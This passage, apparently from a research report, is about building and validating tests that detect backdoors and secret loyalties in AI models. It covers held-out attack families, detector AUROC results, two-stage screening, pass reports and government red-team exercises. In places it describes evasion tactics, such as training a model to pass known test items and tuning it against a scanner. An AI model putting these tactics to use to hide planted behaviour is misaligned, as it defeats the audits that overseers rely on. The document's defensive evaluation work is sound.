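To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%, a designer must test 299 clean models and get no false alarms. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 473 models. Auditing five clean models 60 times each is not equivalent to auditing 300 different models, because the result still depends on which five the designer picked.

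### Separate teams and secret test items

People who know how a backdoor works tend to build tests that find it. So one team should plant the behaviours and another should detect them, while a referee keeps the record of which models were modified. The planting team should receive an aim, such as favouring one supplier without getting caught, and choose its own method. The detecting team should know that some models are clean but not how many.

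Test items also need protection. An attacker who has the items can train the model to behave well on them, and one who has the scanner can keep adjusting the model until it passes. Secrecy may slow an attacker, but testers should still measure how the suite performs when the team planting the modifications has a full copy of it.

One safeguard is to write some of the items after all training has finished. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay loyal to the person they represent. Of its 75 public items, 25 were written this way, so nobody could have trained a model on them, even by accident.

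Private items also become less reliable with use, because a hosted service can record every prompt a tester sends. The tester can replace each item after a few uses. Running old and new items on the same clean model shows whether they are equally difficult. Before each test, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the items. The hash reveals nothing about them, but once the tester retires and publishes them, anyone can use it to confirm that the tester didn't change them after seeing the results.

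New items add little if they closely resemble the old ones. For their evaluation, Lamerton and Roger used different AI models from those that wrote the training conversations, and added user traits and writing styles absent from the training data. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) acknowledges that closely related prompts ended up in both its training and validation sets, which inflated the validation results.

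### Testing every checkpoint and the deployed system

Banerjee and Aarne recommend automatic black-box and white-box tests after pretraining and at several points during post-training. They also want developers to keep a signed record of each checkpoint, including its data sources, training settings and test results, which would help investigators work out when a problem discovered later first arose.

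Thorough audits of very large models are expensive, so a developer could run quick scans on every checkpoint and the full suite only on release candidates. The final test should cover the exact system that users will get, including its adapters, chat template, system prompt and tools. Changing the hardware or number format, or fine-tuning the model later, can affect whether a planted behaviour appears.

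### Estimating performance on the unknown

Nobody can measure a detection rate on attacks that do not exist yet. A designer can get a rough estimate by treating a known attack as if it were unknown:

1. Sort the modified models into attack families, according to how somebody planted the behaviour, what activates it and what it does.
2. Remove one family, along with any close variants.
3. Develop the detector on the rest, including its thresholds.
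4. Freeze the detector and test it on the missing family.
5. Repeat with each family, then report every result and highlight the worst.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors that read only an adapter's weights. Its detector is a simple classifier trained on statistics that summarise the weight change in each attention head, such as the largest singular values. The study used a public library of 13,300 adapters. On new adapters with familiar attacks, the detector's AUROC was 0.999.

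They then trained the detector on three of four text attacks, which used inserted sentences, rare words, sentence structures and writing styles as triggers. AUROC on the attack left out of training ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. In a test with more varied attacks, datasets and adapters, the lowest AUROC on an attack absent from training was 0.64. When training excluded a type of adapter called AdaLoRA, AUROC fell to 0.26, meaning the detector usually ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

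*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector with 100% accuracy, up from 97% in an earlier version of the paper, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. That score may not predict how well it detects new attacks, because the test adapters, though new, had the same two triggers as the adapters used to develop the detector. When Pitzalis and colleagues tried the method on unfamiliar attacks, its average AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. They seem to have tested an older version with 5 features, so the new one, which has 20, may do better.

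In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a single backdoor, which switched off a model's refusals, and then applied the detector unchanged to backdoors with other triggers and payloads. The detector identifies triggered prompts and does not classify whole models.

| Detector | Kept out of development | AUROC on what was kept out |
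|---|---|---|
| Pitzalis and colleagues | One of four text attacks | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| PEFTGuard, an older detector | One of four text attacks | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Older version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector | One of four text attacks | 0.37 to 0.60 |
| Pitzalis and colleagues | One setting from a more varied collection | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| Pitzalis and colleagues | One type of adapter | 0.26 to 1.00 |
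| Mahmoud and colleagues | All backdoors except one | 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model |

PEFTGuard's figures may be too low, because Pitzalis and colleagues limited its training to 24 hours. None of the figures is a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, which a buyer needs.

How an attacker plants a behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour itself. Mahmoud and colleagues planted the same sentiment backdoor by fine-tuning an adapter and by editing weights directly. Suppressing one internal feature cut the attack success rate by 96% for the adapter and by 42% for the edited weights. If a designer chose which attacks to hold out by payload alone, any weight-edited models with other payloads would stay in the development set, and the test would not show how well the detector works on an unfamiliar planting method.

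*DetectViT* (2026) tested detectors for image models on five additional attacks. Every older detector did badly on at least one attack, and one detector caught none of the triggered pictures in one of them. Averaging the results hides this kind of failure. An attacker who knew about the weakness would use that attack, so the worst result is the most useful one to report.

Even the worst result among the tested families may be optimistic. If the next attack were drawn at random from the same pool as four tested families, it would have a 1 in 5 chance of being harder to detect than all of them. Testing 19 families would reduce that chance to 1 in 20. But a real attacker will deliberately look for an attack that is hard to detect.

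A held-out family also becomes less useful as a test with repeated use. A designer who sees a bad result, changes the detector and tests again has started developing on that family, so at least one family should stay with the planting team until the end. The detector can memorise models as well as prompts. *WaXup* (2026) found that a detector that gets models to describe their own hidden behaviour quickly memorised its 520 training models. Adding models made by averaging the weights of existing ones to the training set improved the detector's results on AuditBench.

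TrojAI's detectors often transferred poorly even between rounds of image classifiers. Reese and colleagues also report that moving a method to a new field, such as from images to language, took the teams a lot of work. A detector's results on held-out image attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on language models.

### A worked plan for 100,000 models

Suppose a model-sharing site wants to check 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 has a malicious modification. It starts with a weight scan that has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The scan flags 95 of the 100 modified models, but also 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 9% of the 1,094 flags are correct.

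The site should not reject models on that evidence, but the scan has reduced the number that need a closer look by almost 99%. The site can now run a slower behavioural test on the flagged models. Assume this test also has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. If its errors are independent of the scan's, it flags 90 of the modified models and 10 of the clean ones, so 90% of the remaining flags are correct.

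Errors are rarely so independent. A harmless model with unusual training data might set off both tests. If the correlation between their false alarms is ρ, the behavioural test repeats this share of the scan's false alarms:

b + ρ(1 − b)

Here b is the 1% false positive rate. The tests are independent when ρ is 0 and always make the same mistakes when it is 1. Replacing b with the 95% detection rate gives the share of modified models that the behavioural test confirms. The table assumes the same correlation for both rates.

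| Correlation | Modified models flagged by both tests | Clean models flagged by both tests | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 91 | 109 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 92 | 307 | 23% |
| 1 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

A correlation of only 0.1 halves the share of flags that are correct. A designer should therefore choose tests that depend on different evidence, even if one is slightly less accurate. Two weight scanners developed on the same models would be a bad pair. A weight scan followed by name swaps is more promising, provided the two tests don't use the same reference model as a baseline.

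The designer has to measure the correlation by running both tests on the same clean models. The scan would produce only about ten false alarms on 1,000 clean models, too few to show how often the behavioural test also flags the same models, compared with about 100 on 10,000.

If the scan costs $1 per model and the behavioural test costs $500, testing in two stages would cost about $650,000, compared with $50 million for giving every model the behavioural test. Human auditors could then examine the models that fail both tests, starting with those intended for sensitive work.

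If the site investigates only models that fail both tests, it misses about 10 modified models, compared with 5 when it uses the scan alone. It could instead investigate any model that fails either test, which would catch nearly all the modified ones if the tests were independent. But then it would have to run both tests on every model and deal with almost 2,000 false alarms.

All of this assumes that the tests detect 95% of attacks. At that rate, a model that passes the scan has a 1 in 20,000 chance of having been modified. If the tests detect only 30% of attacks of a new kind, the chance is about 1 in 1,400, not much lower than the 1 in 1,000 before the scan.

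Real figures can be worse than the ones in this plan. Egler and colleagues' best auditing agent detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. If 1 in 1,000 models were modified, only about 5% of the models it flagged would be modified ones.

### What a pass report should say

"No backdoor found" is true of any model that nobody has tested properly. A useful pass report describes what the tester could have found, with enough detail for a buyer to spot the gaps. For an imaginary model, it might read:

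> We tested the model files with the hash below, together with their chat template and system prompt. We had the weights but not the training data, and we knew of no specific principal or trigger. The tests covered four of the six cells in our grid, and did not cover behaviour that is active all the time. In trials, the suite flagged 26 of 40 modified models from an attack family that we had kept out of development (65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 79%). This was the lowest detection rate of the eight families. The suite flagged 2 of 300 harmlessly fine-tuned models (0.7%, interval 0.1% to 2.4%). It did not flag the model we tested here. This result no longer applies if the files change, and it does not show that the model has no backdoor.

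The statement about what the tester knew matters because *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that whether black-box tests reveal anything can depend on knowing the principal. A buyer who saw only "passed 150 black-box tests" couldn't tell whether the auditors knew whom to ask about.

The report should also say who made the modified models for the trials, how much time they had, and whether they had a copy of the suite. It should give the date and name anyone who paid for the work. It can leave out the private test items but should include their hash. If the tester looked at several thresholds, the report should give the one chosen before the trials began.

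A buyer also needs to know how the tester handled any flags. Failing the weight scan and then passing the behavioural test is a different result from passing both, so the report should include the tester's reasons for accepting the explanation for the failed scan.

### Government red-team exercises

A company that hires its own planting team will probably get people with similar training and a limited budget. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund exercises in which outside experts attack AI companies. They argue that most companies lack the expertise to defend themselves against foreign intelligence services, which government agencies have decades of experience countering.

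Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only public tools and ordinary equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses, and the findings led to what eventually became US Cyber Command.

Banerjee and Aarne would split the work because few people are expert in both break-ins and machine learning. Intelligence agencies would try to reach a company's training data and computers. Private security firms would start with that access and try to corrupt a model. Early rounds would give these firms every advantage, including knowledge of the defences, and later rounds would remove the advantages one at a time. This would show how strong the defences must be to stop an attack.

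The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for AI developers with large federal contracts. For test designers, its most valuable product would be a supply of models modified by people using different methods, which could serve as held-out attack families. Reese and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems.

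The exercises would be expensive and somewhat unrealistic. Attacking a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing, so Banerjee and Aarne propose using separate computers and copies of the training process. They are unsure whether this is realistic enough. They also do not know how to test the poisoning of pretraining data, because later training may remove the planted behaviour. Finding out would require running the whole training process, and if the poison survived in a real model, the developer might have to start again.

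How much a successful defence would prove depends on the attackers' budget. Banerjee and Aarne's highest security level is meant to withstand attackers with 1,000 people, several years and almost $1 billion. An exercise is unlikely to come close to that, so any report on it should state how many people took part and for how long.

Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results, so that they don't become a guide for attackers, and share anonymized lessons among the companies involved. But buyers and independent researchers would then learn little about which detectors failed. A government could also be the one a model is secretly loyal to, and an exercise would give government teams practice at planting such a loyalty and access to the systems where it could matter. A company would need its own record of everything the teams changed, and somebody outside the government to check that they had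 undone every change.
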